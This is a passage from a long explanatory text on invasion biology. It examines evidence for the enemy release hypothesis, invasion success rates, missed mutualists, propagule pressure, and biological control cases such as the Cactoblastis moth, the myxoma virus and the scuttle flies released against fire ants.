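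DeWalt, Denslow and Ickes (2004) tested enemy release in *Natural-enemy release facilitates habitat expansion of the invasive tropical shrub Clidemia hirta*. The shrub does not grow in forest in its native range in Central and South America, but it vigorously invades forest in Hawaii. DeWalt and colleagues planted it in forest understorey and in open ground in both Costa Rica and Hawaii. They sprayed some plants with insecticide, some with fungicide, some with both, and the rest with water alone.

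In the Costa Rican forest, survival rose by 12 per cent with insecticide, 19 per cent with fungicide and 41 per cent with both. Neither chemical affected survival in open ground in Costa Rica or anywhere in Hawaii. Fungicide also made the surviving plants grow faster in both Costa Rican habitats, but not in Hawaii. Unsprayed plants had lost five times as much of their leaf area in Costa Rica as in Hawaii.

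This is strong evidence for release, because the same treatment helped the plant where its enemies were present and did nothing where they were absent. It also shows that release can depend on the habitat. Leaf damage in Costa Rica was about the same in the open as under the trees, yet enemies reduced survival only under the trees. A plant in deep shade may be less able to replace lost tissue, although the experiment did not test this. A study done only in the open would have found that enemies made no difference to the shrub's survival.

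European beachgrass gave the opposite result. In California, where it is introduced, it has 33 per cent fewer kinds of harmful root fungus and 90 per cent fewer kinds of harmful root worm than in the Netherlands. But when researchers sterilised the soil to remove the remaining enemies, they found no sign that having fewer enemies had helped seeds germinate or seedlings survive and grow.

The evidence from black cherry is mixed. Soil pathogens killed crowded seedlings in the tree's native range but not in its introduced range, which supports enemy release. Seedlings also grew more than twice as well in soil from the introduced range, but they did so whether or not the researchers had sterilised it. Colautti and colleagues conclude that something else, probably the soil's physical or chemical conditions, caused the better growth. Without the sterilised soil for comparison, the better growth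 would have looked like an effect of escaping enemies.

### Why the answer depends on the comparison

Suppose insects eat 30 per cent of a shrub's leaves in its native range and 10 per cent in its introduced range, where it has become invasive. Native shrubs growing beside it also lose 10 per cent, and so does another introduced shrub that has never spread. The invader suffers two thirds less damage than its own species does at home, but no less than its native neighbours or the other introduced shrub. These results are all correct because each comparison measures something different.

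| Comparison | What stays the same | Main weakness | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One species in its native and introduced ranges | The species | Climate, soil and neighbours differ as well | Fewer enemies, and often less damage, in the introduced range |
| Introduced and native species in one place | The surroundings | The species may differ in their defences for reasons unrelated to their origin | Mixed |
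| Invasive and harmless introduced species | Both are newcomers | Few studies, with inconsistent definitions of "invasive" | Little sign that release separates them |

The escape from enemies looks much larger when introduced species are compared with their own populations at home than when they are compared with native species in the new range. Zeng and colleagues estimated that enemy pressure on introduced species was 30 per cent of its level at home and 57 per cent of the level on related native species. In the older review by Colautti and colleagues, nearly all the comparisons between home and introduced ranges at least partly supported the hypothesis. But of the 13 studies that compared introduced and native species in one place, four found that the introduced species suffered less, four found that they suffered more, and five found no difference.

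A comparison within one place matters because an introduced plant competes with its new neighbours, not with its relatives at home. If insects eat as much of the native plants as of the introduced one, the introduced plant has escaped some enemies without gaining an advantage over its competitors. Such comparisons are most informative when the plants are closely related, since an oak and an orchid would attract different insects regardless of origin. Meijer and colleagues argue that the best studies would make both comparisons in both directions, but very few have.

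The most comprehensive count of the evidence, by Tina Heger and Jonathan Jeschke, combines all these designs. It covers 248 tests of enemy release from 163 articles. Of these, 105 supported the hypothesis, 101 cast doubt on it and 42 gave mixed results, such as fewer enemy species but no fewer individual enemies. Because the tests examined different claims, the nearly equal counts don't mean that the hypothesis has about an even chance of being true.

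In *Machine learning with the hierarchy‐of‐hypotheses (HoH) approach discovers novel pattern*, Ryo, Jeschke and colleagues (2019) looked for what separated the supportive tests from the others, using a decision tree, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the tests into the two groups whose conclusions differ most. The type of comparison mattered most: tests that compared one species across two ranges tended to support the hypothesis, while other types were more likely to cast doubt on it. Observational tests also tended to support it, while experiments tended to cast doubt on it. When experts grouped the same tests by hand, they found that introduced species often had less damage and fewer infestations, but found little evidence that they performed better.

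The tree also showed, unexpectedly, that more than 80 per cent of the tests involving Asia supported the hypothesis, whether the species had come from Asia or been taken there. Ryo and colleagues had no explanation and noted that it might be chance, which is plausible with only 26 cases. Their method also gave careful experiments and quick surveys equal weight, so the totals summarise researchers' conclusions but don't measure how strong the effect is.

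Despite this mixed record, enemy release compares well with other explanations. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) reviewed six leading hypotheses in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* and placed enemy release among the three with better support.

### Where the tests are missing

Nearly all the experiments that remove enemies in both ranges have used land plants. Yet enemies in the native range have, on average, particularly weak effects on land plants and strong effects on marine organisms and freshwater plants. Researchers have therefore run most of the decisive experiments on the group in which release is least likely to matter. The weak average result for fitness may partly reflect this choice, and may understate the effect of release in lakes and seas.

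Zeng and colleagues found that enemy pressure fell more among molluscs and fish than among insects and algae. The results for molluscs and fish fit the idea that enemy release matters more in water, but the results for algae do not. Experiments could settle the question by showing whether the missing enemies had limited the algae in their native range.

Fewer experiments have tested enemy release in animals than in plants, and their results also depend on conditions. Parasitic wasps attack the larvae of the African fig fly, an invasive crop pest. In laboratory tests, *Strength of Enemy Release From Parasitoids Is Context Dependent* found that the fly's advantage depended on how crowded the larvae were. One of the wasps reduced the number of flies that emerged, but this effect may weaken where the wasp has more suitable hosts.

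Researchers have also tested specialist enemies less than their importance to the theory would suggest, and few studies compare a species with and without its enemies. Escape from generalists may matter too, but a survey that looked only for missing specialists would overlook it. *Enemy release from the effects of generalist granivores* reports that escape from generalist seed-eaters can help cheatgrass, a Eurasian grass, invade the Great Basin Desert of the western United States.

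Introduced species acquire enemies over time. *When the novelty wears off* cites a meta-analysis suggesting that release may last as little as 50 years. Studies of old and recent introductions may therefore disagree even if release helped both groups of species at first.

### Why some species spread and others do not

Almost every introduced species loses enemies, and most never become invasive. Suppose people introduce 1,000 plant species, 100 of them become invasive, and 95 per cent of both the invasive and the non-invasive species lose most of their enemies. Of the 950 species that lost most of their enemies, 95 are invasive. That is 10 per cent, the same share as among all 1,000, so knowing that a species has lost most of its enemies would not help anyone predict whether it will spread.

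Mitchell and Power found some evidence that the degree of enemy loss matters. European plants that had escaped a larger share of their fungi and viruses appeared more widely on American lists of harmful weeds. The weeds' wide distribution alone can't easily explain this, since widespread plants usually have more kinds of pathogen. But the authorities that compile these lists define harm inconsistently, and the finding is only a correlation. Torchin and Mitchell call for experiments to test whether release caused the damage.

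The Australian study suggests otherwise. All 16 plants tended to have less leaf damage in Australia, but Weeds Australia, a national weed database, lists only six of them as invasive. The plants with the greatest release did not occupy the largest areas, either. The study covered only 16 species, all widespread in southeastern Australia, so it could have missed a moderate relationship. It also included no species that had failed to establish or had remained rare, so it could not test whether release separates successful introductions from unsuccessful ones.

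In 2004, Colautti and colleagues found no study that had tested enemy release in harmless introduced species. In the larger set of tests that Ryo and colleagues analysed, comparisons between invasive and harmless introduced species more often cast doubt on the hypothesis than supported it. This is the weakest point in the argument for enemy release, because the hypothesis is supposed to explain why some introduced species become invasive while others stay harmless.

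Release from enemies could be important even if it is only weakly linked to spread. For example, an invasion might require both release and a suitable climate. If nearly all newcomers had escaped their enemies but only some had a suitable climate, climate would predict which species spread, yet restoring the enemies could still stop the invasion. Comparing invasive and harmless species cannot rule this out, but an experiment on the invader can, provided that it measures population growth as well as damage to individuals.

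Colautti and colleagues suggest comparing several introduced populations of one species, both abundant and sparse. Such populations can vary widely. In spotted knapweed, sterilising the soil changed growth by anything from a 24 per cent decrease to a 900 per cent increase, depending on which native or introduced population the soil came from. The average effect supported release more than the alternatives. If release drives the invasion, knapweed should be most abundant where its soil enemies are weakest, but nobody had checked whether it was.

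### Do released plants trade defence for growth?

In 1995 Bernd Blossey and Rolf Nötzold proposed that escape from enemies could also change the species itself. Their example was purple loosestrife, a European wetland plant that spread in North America. Where the insects that specialise in eating it are missing, the population should evolve to be less defended and more competitive. Ecologists call this the evolution of increased competitive ability. It is the inherited form of compensatory release, the shift of resources from unneeded defences into growth.

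Better soil or fewer insects could make plants larger in the introduced range without any evolution, so larger plants there do not confirm the idea. Researchers therefore grow plants from both ranges together in one greenhouse or garden, so that the remaining differences are mainly inherited. In *Meta-analysis reveals evolution in invasive plant species*, Felker-Quinn, Schweitzer and Bailey (2013) combined 347 comparisons from 27 studies of this kind. They required at least two populations from each range, because an ordinary local difference between two single populations could look like the effect of invasion.

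They found no general loss of defence in plants from the introduced range. The plants' chemical and physical defences were not consistently weaker, insects did not feed more successfully on them, and they did not suffer more damage. They grew larger when they had little or no competition, but they did not reproduce more. They were also no better at withstanding competition from other plants, although better competitive ability is the hypothesis's most important prediction. Only five studies had tested competition directly, so the evidence on it is limited.

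The results for different insects supported the idea more. Plants from the native range suffered less damage than introduced plants from insects that live only in the native range, as expected if introduced plants have lost defences they no longer use. But the introduced plants were better defended against insects that live in both ranges. This suggests that defences may change to match the enemies a population meets, instead of simply declining. It is also consistent with introduced plants rarely escaping all their enemies.

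Felker-Quinn and colleagues also tested for inherited change in any direction and found it in every group of traits. But they treated every difference as positive, whether the introduced plants had more or less of a trait, so even chance differences would have produced an average above zero. Evolution after introduction is likely on other grounds, but this calculation cannot show how much has occurred.

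The proposed mechanism can work. In an experiment that Felker-Quinn and colleagues cite, researchers used insecticide to keep insects off evening primrose, and plants with high levels of certain defensive chemicals became less common within a few generations. The question is whether this happens often enough, and frees enough resources, to explain invasions in general.

One difficulty is that researchers usually do not know which native population the founders came from. Brandenburger, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of defense and herbivory in introduced plants*, avoided this problem by studying a beach daisy whose source they could identify from its DNA. The plant reached Australia in the 1930s, and its Australian populations descend from one near Arniston in South Africa. The team grew plants from both places in a glasshouse, then studied their offspring to reduce the effect of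 the conditions in which the original seeds had formed.

The Australian daisies had softer leaves and fewer phenolics, a group of defensive chemicals. But they had more alkaloids, which are often poisonous, and more leaf hairs, which hinder small insects. Overall, their defences were no weaker, and five kinds of plant-eating animal showed no general preference for leaves from either population. A study that measured only some of these traits could have reported either a loss or a gain in defence, depending on which ones it measured.

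The shrub that invaded Hawaii's forests does not support the idea either. DeWalt (2003) grew plants from Hawaii and Costa Rica together in bright light and in shade, and found few important differences in their growth, photosynthesis or how they divided resources between their parts. Insects and fungi killed many of the shrubs planted under the trees in Costa Rica but not in Hawaii, so the shrub could live in Hawaii's forests without having evolved to grow faster.

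## Why most introductions fail, and what else makes the others succeed

Many introduced species die out within a few generations, and most of the survivors never spread far. An explanation of invasions has to cover these failures as well as the successes.

### How often introductions succeed

The best-known estimate is the tens rule, which Mark Williamson and K. C. Brown proposed in 1986 after studying invasions of Britain. It holds that about 10 per cent of the species people transport beyond their native range reach the wild, about 10 per cent of those establish, and about 10 per cent of the established species become invasive or turn into pests. About one in a hundred species that reach the wild therefore becomes a pest. Williamson later allowed a range of 5 to 20 per cent at each step, which puts the overall figure between one in 400 and one in 25.

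Most later counts fall outside even that range. Of 74 tests that Jeschke and colleagues reviewed, only 28 per cent supported the rule. The original analysis of plants covered small groups of species in Great Britain and Australia. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) used records of more than 12,000 species in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*. According to *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary from the American research centre NE CASC, an average of 17 to 25 per cent of established plants had become invasive, which in this count means harmful. The share ranged from 7.2 per cent on some mainlands to 33 per cent on tropical islands.

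Vertebrates succeed far more often. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) covers all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. People had carried about 5 per cent of these species across the Atlantic. About half of those became established, and about half of the established species spread. Jeschke's wider survey, *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, found that 79 per cent of introduced mammals and 50 per cent of introduced birds had become established.

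These rates are probably too high, because many failures go unrecorded. If 20 of 100 introduced species establish, and observers record all 20 but only 20 of the 80 that died out, the success rate appears to be 50 per cent rather than 20. *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain* (Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff, 2012) showed that missing failures had inflated the figures for birds in both places.

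Rates for recent arrivals can instead be too low, because some of those species have not had time to spread. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, examined 7,866 ornamental plants grown in Hawaii. Overall, 5.3 per cent had established outside cultivation, but the rate was 31 per cent among the 815 species introduced more than 80 years earlier and about 2 per cent among the more recent ones. Gardeners may also have brought in the hardiest plants first, so time may not account for the whole difference.

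| Group | Established, of those introduced | Invasive or weedy, of those introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 10% | 1% |
| Mammals, islands and continents (Jeschke) | 79% | 50% |
| Birds, islands and continents (Jeschke) | 50% | 17% |
| Fish, mammals and birds, between Europe and North America (Jeschke and Strayer) | about 50% | about 25% |
| Ornamental plants in Hawaii (Schmidt and Drake) | 5.3% | 1.8% |
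| The same, introduced more than 80 years earlier | 31% | 11% |

*Advancing the missed mutualist hypothesis* (Moles, Dalrymple and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that about 60 per cent of introduced species, across all groups, fail to establish. If a fifth of the other 40 per cent become invasive, about 8 in every 100 introduced species will invade. That is well above the 1 in 100 given by the tens rule, but most introduced species still don't become invasive.

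### Newcomers lose partners too

A mutualist is a species that benefits another and benefits in return, such as a bee that pollinates a flower while feeding on its nectar. An introduced plant that leaves its enemies behind can also leave behind its pollinators, the animals that scatter its seeds, and the soil fungi that help feed its roots. These partners may never reach the new region, may not tolerate its climate, or may arrive in numbers too small to survive. Ecologists have studied this loss much less than the loss of enemies. Moles and colleagues searched a database of scientific papers and found 1,084 that used the phrase "enemy release" and three that mentioned missed mutualists.

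They then combined the studies that had measured a plant's partners in the same way in both ranges. Plants had 1.9 times as many partner species in the native range as in the introduced range, and interacted with partners 2.3 times as often. The first figure is based on only eight plant species and the second on nine, and all the data are on pollination or seed dispersal. Seven of the eight had more partners in the native range, and seven of the nine interacted with them more often there. The differences can be large. Animals that disperse seeds visited one Australian wattle 13.9 times as often in Australia as in Portugal.

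Fewer visits do not always mean fewer offspring, because one good pollinator can replace several poor ones. Hummingbirds pollinate tree tobacco in South America, but introduced populations without specialised bird pollinators have switched to fertilising themselves. The evidence on soil fungi is mixed. Lodgepole pine seedlings in sterile soil gained twice as much weight with added soil from the native range as with added soil from the introduced range. In Argentina, ponderosa pines growing farther from plantations had fewer fungal partners on their roots, but their seedlings grew and survived about as well.

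All these plants had established, so the comparison leaves out any species that died for lack of a partner. Anemonefish may be an example. They cannot live without certain sea anemones, which occur only in the Indian and Pacific oceans. They are popular in aquariums, and people often release unwanted fish into the Caribbean and the Mediterranean, but no anemonefish population has established in either sea.

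A population that loses its partners along with its enemies has lower gains as well as lower losses. In the earlier worked example, escaping four fifths of its losses to enemies raised a species' growth rate (*r*) from 0.05 to 0.49. If the move also halves its gains, from 0.60 to 0.30, *r* rises only to 0.19. If its gains fall to 0.10, *r* is −0.01 and the population dies out. A missing partner may arrive later, so a species could stay scarce for decades and then begin to spread with no change in its enemies. Foresters, for instance, add fungi to the soil of pine plantations around the world with almost no oversight, and this could help pines invade land where they had struggled.

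### How many arrive, and how often

*A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* links 39 hypotheses to invasion success. The hypothesis with the most consistent evidence concerns propagule pressure, the total number of individuals people introduce across all releases.

Small populations can die out by bad luck even in a suitable place, which the US National Academies call stochastic extinction. The chance that all founders are the same sex is one in two for a pair, but one in 512 for a group of ten. Larger groups are also more likely to survive a bad winter and to exceed the threshold that a strong Allee effect creates.

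Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined 56 studies and found that larger introductions established more often in every subset they examined. In the 11 experiments where researchers chose the number of founders, each tenfold increase multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11 (95 per cent credible interval 7 to 18.5). For example, if ten founders have a 20 per cent chance of establishing, a hundred have about a 74 per cent chance. Most of the increase in establishment came between 10 and 100 individuals, and even large groups sometimes failed.

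Cassey and colleagues found the pattern equally in small field experiments and global surveys, although some critics had suspected that it came mainly from historical releases of birds in New Zealand. The effect was weaker in studies that controlled for other variables, so some of it may reflect traits such as fecundity. The experiments mostly avoid this problem, but all of them used animals, and the effect was smaller overall in plants.

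Biological control is the deliberate release of a pest's enemies. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* reports that 61 per cent of species released against weeds became established, far more than the tens rule predicts, and attributes this partly to the large numbers released. But practitioners also choose species that suit the climate and have plenty of the target weed to eat, so the numbers released don't fully explain the high rate.

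Repeated small introductions can establish a species even when a single one would probably fail. If each has a 10 per cent chance of success, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^*n* after *n* attempts, or 65 per cent after ten and 88 per cent after twenty. In practice the attempts are not fully independent, because they will all fail if the place is too cold for the species. Later arrivals may also bring parasites that the first founders lacked, as may have happened with black rats arriving by ship. Repeated introduction can therefore help a species establish while reducing its release from enemies.

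### Fast growth and large appetites

Some species may succeed because they grow or feed faster than resident species. An animal's food intake rises as food becomes more plentiful, then levels off when the animal can't eat any faster. Faria, Cuthbert and colleagues (2025), in *Non-native species have higher consumption rates than their native counterparts*, compared introduced animals with similar native ones that ate the same food. The introduced animals' maximum intake was 70 per cent higher on average. They also tended to eat more when food was scarce, but that difference was not statistically significant.

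In the growth equation, this advantage could matter as much as a large escape from enemies. If births rose in proportion to food, 70 per cent more food would raise the gain from 0.60 to 1.02. With losses unchanged at 0.55, *r* would be 0.47, almost the same as after losing four fifths of the enemies. However, births rarely rise in proportion to food, and the animals in these studies were successful enough to attract researchers' attention. The two explanations also overlap, since an animal with fewer parasites may be able to eat more.

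Fast growth can also let a plant succeed while under attack. In a large experiment with planted communities, *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities* found that introduced plants became dominant even though they attracted plant-eating animals and so had not escaped their enemies.

Traits have been less useful for predicting which species will establish. *Invaders on the Wing*, a review of a book on bird invasions, notes that earlier studies had generally failed to find a link between traits and establishment. Traits may be more useful predictors in plants. *Plant invasion and naturalization are influenced by genome size* (2024) found that plants' adaptive strategies were pivotal, although their influence varied between stages of invasion. Human assistance also contributed substantially to both establishment and later spread.

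### Disturbed ground and spare resources

Ploughing, felling, fire and floods kill resident plants and leave light, water and nutrients unused. A fast-growing newcomer can take them before the residents recover. Elton wrote in 1958, in a passage Cohen quotes, that invasions occur most often on land that people have cultivated or greatly modified.

A disturbed field may contain many introduced species because it is disturbed, or because more of them arrived there, since people also introduce the most species around farms, roads and ports. Jeschke and colleagues report that data from plants support the disturbance hypothesis only weakly. A convincing test would be to sow equal numbers of seeds on disturbed and undisturbed plots, then follow the plants long enough to see whether they persist once the resident plants grow back.

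### Chemicals the residents have never met

Many plants release chemicals that harm their neighbours. The novel weapons hypothesis proposes that these chemicals do more damage in a new range, where the resident species have had no chance to evolve tolerance. Ecologists also apply the idea to animals, and the cane toad's poison fits it well.

In the review by Jeschke and colleagues, 74 per cent of 23 tests supported the novel weapons hypothesis, compared with 54 per cent of 106 tests for enemy release. But all 23 novel weapons tests involved land plants, and support was 25 percentage points lower in the more recent half of the studies. Support for new hypotheses often declines like this, partly because researchers begin with the species in which the effect looks strongest and journals prefer positive results.

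*Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which extracts from three invasive plants of the daisy family harmed earthworms more than extracts from native plants did. Root extracts of staghorn sumac stunted marigolds and reduced the activity of soil microbes. These results show that the chemicals are toxic, but the hypothesis also requires them to be more toxic to species that have never encountered them. Mexican sunflower, another of the review's examples, forms dense stands in its native Central America as well as in Asia and Africa, so its success does not seem to depend on neighbours that have never encountered its chemicals. The decisive test would apply the same dose to related plants from the invader's native and introduced ranges.

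### Resistance from the residents

Resident species can stop a newcomer by competing with it, eating it or infecting it, which ecologists call biotic resistance. Elton thought that communities with many species would resist best, since they leave fewer resources unused and contain more potential enemies. Only 29 per cent of the 129 tests that Jeschke and colleagues reviewed supported his prediction, although 55 per cent of the marine tests did. One likely reason is that warm, wet or fertile places suit native and introduced species alike, so surveys find many of both. The low overall figure is therefore weak evidence about whether residents hinder a particular newcomer.

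Sheppard and colleagues (2026) compared the kinds of resistance newcomers face and found that competition from resident plants held them back most, followed by above-ground enemies. Soil enemies had no consistent effect. A species that has left its specialist enemies behind may therefore still face its strongest check in the new range. The finding also suggests that Thellung was right in 1915 to put missing competitors ahead of missing enemies. If competition is usually the main barrier, clearing the resident plants could help a newcomer more than removing its remaining enemies.

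### What this means for prediction

Predicting which species will become invasive is difficult partly because few do. Schmidt and Drake could classify Hawaii's plants with nearly 90 per cent accuracy from their traits and time since introduction. A screening test that correctly identified 90 per cent of the weeds and 90 per cent of the harmless species would catch 127 of the 141 weeds among the 7,866 plants. It would also flag about 770 harmless plants, so only one flagged species in seven would be a weed.

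Harmless newcomers usually lack enemies too, so the absence of enemies is a much weaker signal than such a test. It means more if enemies held the species down at home and the new range has the partners, climate and resources it needs. Official risk assessments already consider some of this. For example, Australian and American assessors rate a plant as less risky if it depends on a specialist pollinator that is missing from the new range.

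A species' record of invading elsewhere is more useful. In Taiwan, introduced birds that had already invaded at least two countries had a 59 per cent chance of establishing, compared with 23 per cent for the others, according to *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds*. The record may reflect the birds' own abilities or how often people release them, but it helps prediction either way.

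The number and size of introductions are also among the few factors that people can control directly. Cassey and colleagues conclude that releases would have to fall to single figures before anyone could be fairly confident that a species will not establish, and that some risk remains even then. If introductions continue, past failures are weak evidence that a species will keep failing, because one that failed ten times in small numbers may still succeed when a larger group arrives in a good year.

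## What happens when enemies arrive or are brought in

If a species spreads because it has left its enemies behind, introducing enemies should make it decline. Biological control tries this on whole populations, over areas far larger than any experimental plot, so it is the most direct test of whether enemies can suppress a species. A success does not prove that missing enemies caused the invasion, because introduced enemies can also suppress a species that spread for other reasons. Failures are hard to interpret too, because an enemy that dies out soon after its release provides no evidence of what an established one would do.

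### Prickly pear and the Cactoblastis moth

Prickly pears are American cacti that settlers brought to Australia. According to the State Library of Queensland, they had infested 60 million acres (24.3 million hectares) of Queensland and New South Wales by the early 1920s and were spreading over a million more each year. The Queensland Department of Primary Industries reports that chemical and mechanical clearing cost so much that owners abandoned enormous areas.

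An early attempt at biological control of the common prickly pear failed. In the larger programme that followed, according to the Invasive Species Council, an Australian conservation group, scientists surveyed 15 countries between 1920 and 1935, imported 52 insect species for testing, and released 12. The tests were partly to make sure that the insects would not attack native plants or crops. The most successful insect was *Cactoblastis cactorum*, a moth from Argentina whose larvae eat the cactus and let in infections that rot it. Landholders had received about 3 billion of the moth's eggs by 1930. By 1933, according to the National Museum of Australia, an estimated 80 per cent of the infested land in Queensland and 50 to 60 per cent in New South Wales was clear of the cactus.

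The original eggs account for almost none of this clearing. By the Invasive Species Council's figures, it takes about 25 million larvae to clear a hectare, so 3 billion larvae could have cleared only 120 hectares, and their descendants cleared the rest. The moths multiplied where cactus was plentiful and declined once they had eaten it, so their control of the cactus strengthened as it spread. Another imported insect, a sap-sucking cochineal bug, also helped. Australia kept no comparable region free of the insects, but the cactus had been advancing for decades and nothing else plausibly explains such a fast reversal.

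The common prickly pear, however, is native to the lands around the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean, while the moth comes from southern South America, so the moth was not an enemy that the cactus had escaped. The campaign showed that an insect could control the cactus, but not that the cactus had spread because it had lost its old enemies.

Australians still use insects against cacti. Beef Central's *Over 70,000 hectares treated for Hudson pear cactus in NSW's west* (2026) describes a programme that releases cochineal insects in the core infestations of another species, Hudson pear, and sprays the outlying ones. This makes sense because an insect that lives on cactus multiplies best where the cactus is dense.

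### Rabbits and the myxoma virus

European rabbits, which are native to Spain, Portugal and southern France, overran much of Australia after settlers released them in the nineteenth century. By 1950 there were about 600 million, by the usual estimate. That year government scientists released the myxoma virus, which mosquitoes and fleas carry from rabbit to rabbit. In its natural host, a South American forest rabbit, the virus causes little more than a lump on the skin. In European rabbits the first strain killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected, and within about two years the population had fallen to perhaps 100 million. Both totals are rough, but the population clearly collapsed.

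The virus soon became less deadly. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues tested strains from the field on laboratory rabbits that had never been exposed to the disease. Within a few years, the most common strains were killing 70 to 95 per cent of these rabbits. A rabbit that stays ill for three or four weeks can infect many more mosquitoes than one that dies within two, because they have more time to pick up the virus. Strains that killed more slowly therefore spread better, and they also left more survivors. Very mild strains spread poorly because rabbits recovered from them too quickly.

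The rabbits became more resistant over the same period. Researchers infected young rabbits from around Lake Urana in New South Wales with one standard strain. It killed about 90 per cent of rabbits from populations that had not yet been through an epidemic, but only about 26 per cent of those born after seven epidemics. Because the strain was the same, the drop in deaths came from resistance that the survivors of each epidemic had passed on.

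If an epidemic infects 80 per cent of a population and kills 99 per cent of those infected, the population falls by 79 per cent. If it kills only 26 per cent of them, the population falls by 21 per cent, which rabbits can replace within one good breeding season. Rabbit numbers recovered in many districts, though not to their old level. In 1995 a second rabbit virus escaped from a field trial on an island and reduced them again, most of all in dry country. Each virus controlled rabbits for years, but that control had to be renewed.

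Two of the most celebrated successes of biological control, myxoma virus against European rabbits and the moth against prickly pear, used enemies that were new to their targets. Neither target had a defence specific to its new enemy, but the rabbits show how quickly such a defence can start to evolve by natural selection.

### Fire ants and the flies that frighten them

The red imported fire ant reached the southern United States from South America in the 1930s. It is a better test of enemy release because scientists brought in enemies it already had in South America. Scuttle flies of the genus *Pseudacteon* hover over fire ants and inject an egg into a worker. The larva moves into the ant's head, which eventually falls off. Scientists established the first of several fly species in Florida in 1997.

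The flies kill few ants. They usually parasitise no more than a few per cent of a colony's workers, and a colony can contain 200,000 workers and a queen that keeps laying eggs. Biologists had hoped that the ants' reaction to the flies would have a larger effect. Workers hide or freeze when a fly appears, so the colony collects less food, which might let native ants take a larger share. But the flies hunt only by day, and the fire ants can forage at night. Lloyd Morrison and Sanford Porter followed fire ant populations in northern Florida as the first fly species spread through them, and found no decline that they could distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

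The interruptions to foraging are real but evidently too small to control the population. The result doesn't rule out enemy release in fire ants, which have many other enemies in South America, including diseases and parasitic ants. It also shows that a specialised, well-established enemy can visibly trouble its host without controlling the host's numbers.

### How often biological control works

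Global records help in judging how typical these cases are. Classical biological control, the kind discussed here, introduces enemies from abroad and leaves them to sustain themselves. *Classical biological control of insect pests of trees* counts 6,158 introductions of predators and parasitoids (insects whose young kill the host they grow on) against 588 insect pests up to 2010. These introductions brought 172 of the pests under control. A similar catalogue for weeds lists 1,555 releases against 175 species up to 2012.

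| Outcome | Releases against weeds | Releases against insect pests |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy established | 63% | 33% |
| Little or no other control needed, as a share of all releases | 14% | 10% |
| The same, as a share of releases that established | 24% | 31% |
| Target species controlled in at least one place | 66% | 29% |

The third row is the most direct evidence on whether enemies can suppress a species, because it excludes releases that never established. In that row, between a quarter and a third of established enemies made other control largely unnecessary. Enemies of insects did no worse than enemies of weeds once established, but far fewer of them established. The last row exaggerates the difference between the two groups, because the weed figure includes any release that reduced the need for other control, while the insect figure includes only those that left little or no need for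 it.

The way practitioners choose targets and enemies affects these rates. They prefer pests for which they can find a promising enemy, and they reuse enemies that have already worked in another country. All 25 cactus species in the weed catalogue came under at least partial control, so the prickly pear belongs to the group where success is most likely. Researchers also publish successes more readily than failures, and a first report may describe a steep decline that later reverses. This may partly explain why the meta-analysis that Xirocostas and colleagues cite found that biological control cut weeds' biomass and reproduction by more than 80 per cent.

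Other biases lower the rates. Seehausen, Afonso and colleagues (2021), in *Classical biological control against insect pests*, call the global figure of about 10 per cent conservative because it includes many poorly designed programmes. By one estimate they cite, climate accounts for about 35 per cent of failures against insects and their relatives. Those failures don't show what the enemy could have done in a suitable climate.

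In their own analysis of Europe, North Africa and the Middle East, 32 per cent of introduced enemies became established, 18 per cent had some impact on the pest and 11 per cent controlled it completely. The enemy's characteristics explained very little. Success depended more on the pest and its host plant, and it rose with the number of introductions, as it does for invaders. Someone choosing a countermeasure may therefore gain more from trying a reasonable one repeatedly than from finding the ideal one.

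### Enemies that arrive unaided

Invaders also gain enemies that nobody deliberately introduces. Some follow the invader from its native range, and others are residents that learn or evolve to attack it. In *Are invaders moving targets?*, Hawkes (2007) combined published comparisons of plants that had been in their new ranges for different lengths of time and found that the initial release from both herbivores and pathogens disappeared over time. According to Xirocostas and colleagues, release was stronger in species introduced less than 50 years earlier, while plants that had been present for 50 to 200 years suffered about as much herbivore damage as in their native range.

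The 50-year figure comes from comparing different species, not from following each one over time. Plants that arrived two centuries ago may have differed from recent arrivals from the start, perhaps because people then moved them in soil along with their pests. Two other comparisons found no effect of time. One covered 35 species. The other, a study of leaf damage in Europe and Australia by Xirocostas and colleagues, covered 16 and found no significant relationship between release and years since introduction (*p* = 0.13). A sample that small can easily miss a moderate trend, so this result weakens the case for a general 50-year limit but doesn't show that release lasts. Schultheis, Berardi and Lau (2015), in *No release for the wicked*, considered both time and range size, and concluded that release is dynamic and not associated with invasiveness.

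Species differ so much in how quickly they acquire enemies that an average may be of little use. Li and colleagues report that the fall armyworm, an American moth whose caterpillars eat maize, had acquired pathogens within three years of invading Africa, some from its native range and some from local moths. They also describe a study in which American pond turtles that had lived beside native turtles for ten years carried parasitic leeches at only one eighteenth of the native turtles' rate.

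An invader can also collapse without deliberate control. In 2012 Meghan Cooling, Phil Lester and colleagues revisited places in New Zealand where Argentine ants had lived and found that the ants had disappeared from 40 per cent of them. Populations lasted 14 years on average, and other ants had at least partly recovered where the Argentine ants had gone. Disease may be one cause. Li and colleagues describe research in which the microbes living with the ants fell from 120 genera to 57 during their invasions, after which the ants picked up new microbes in New Zealand and the United States. But nobody has shown that a pathogen caused the collapse, and low genetic diversity or a poor climate could also have contributed. The same species has occupied large parts of California for over a century, so the New Zealand result is a poor reason to wait for an invader to disappear.

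### Quiet decades before the spread

Some introduced species stay scarce for decades before they spread, a delay ecologists call a lag phase. Part of the lag may be an illusion, because exponential growth is easy to miss while numbers are low. Hawks's *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?* quotes a suggestion that the Mediterranean fruit fly may have lived in California for more than 50 years before anyone discovered it in 1975.

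In other cases the growth rate does change. The University of Wisconsin System describes an island where grazing cattle, an enemy present from the start, held introduced fennel in check for nearly a century. When people removed the cattle, the fennel took over.
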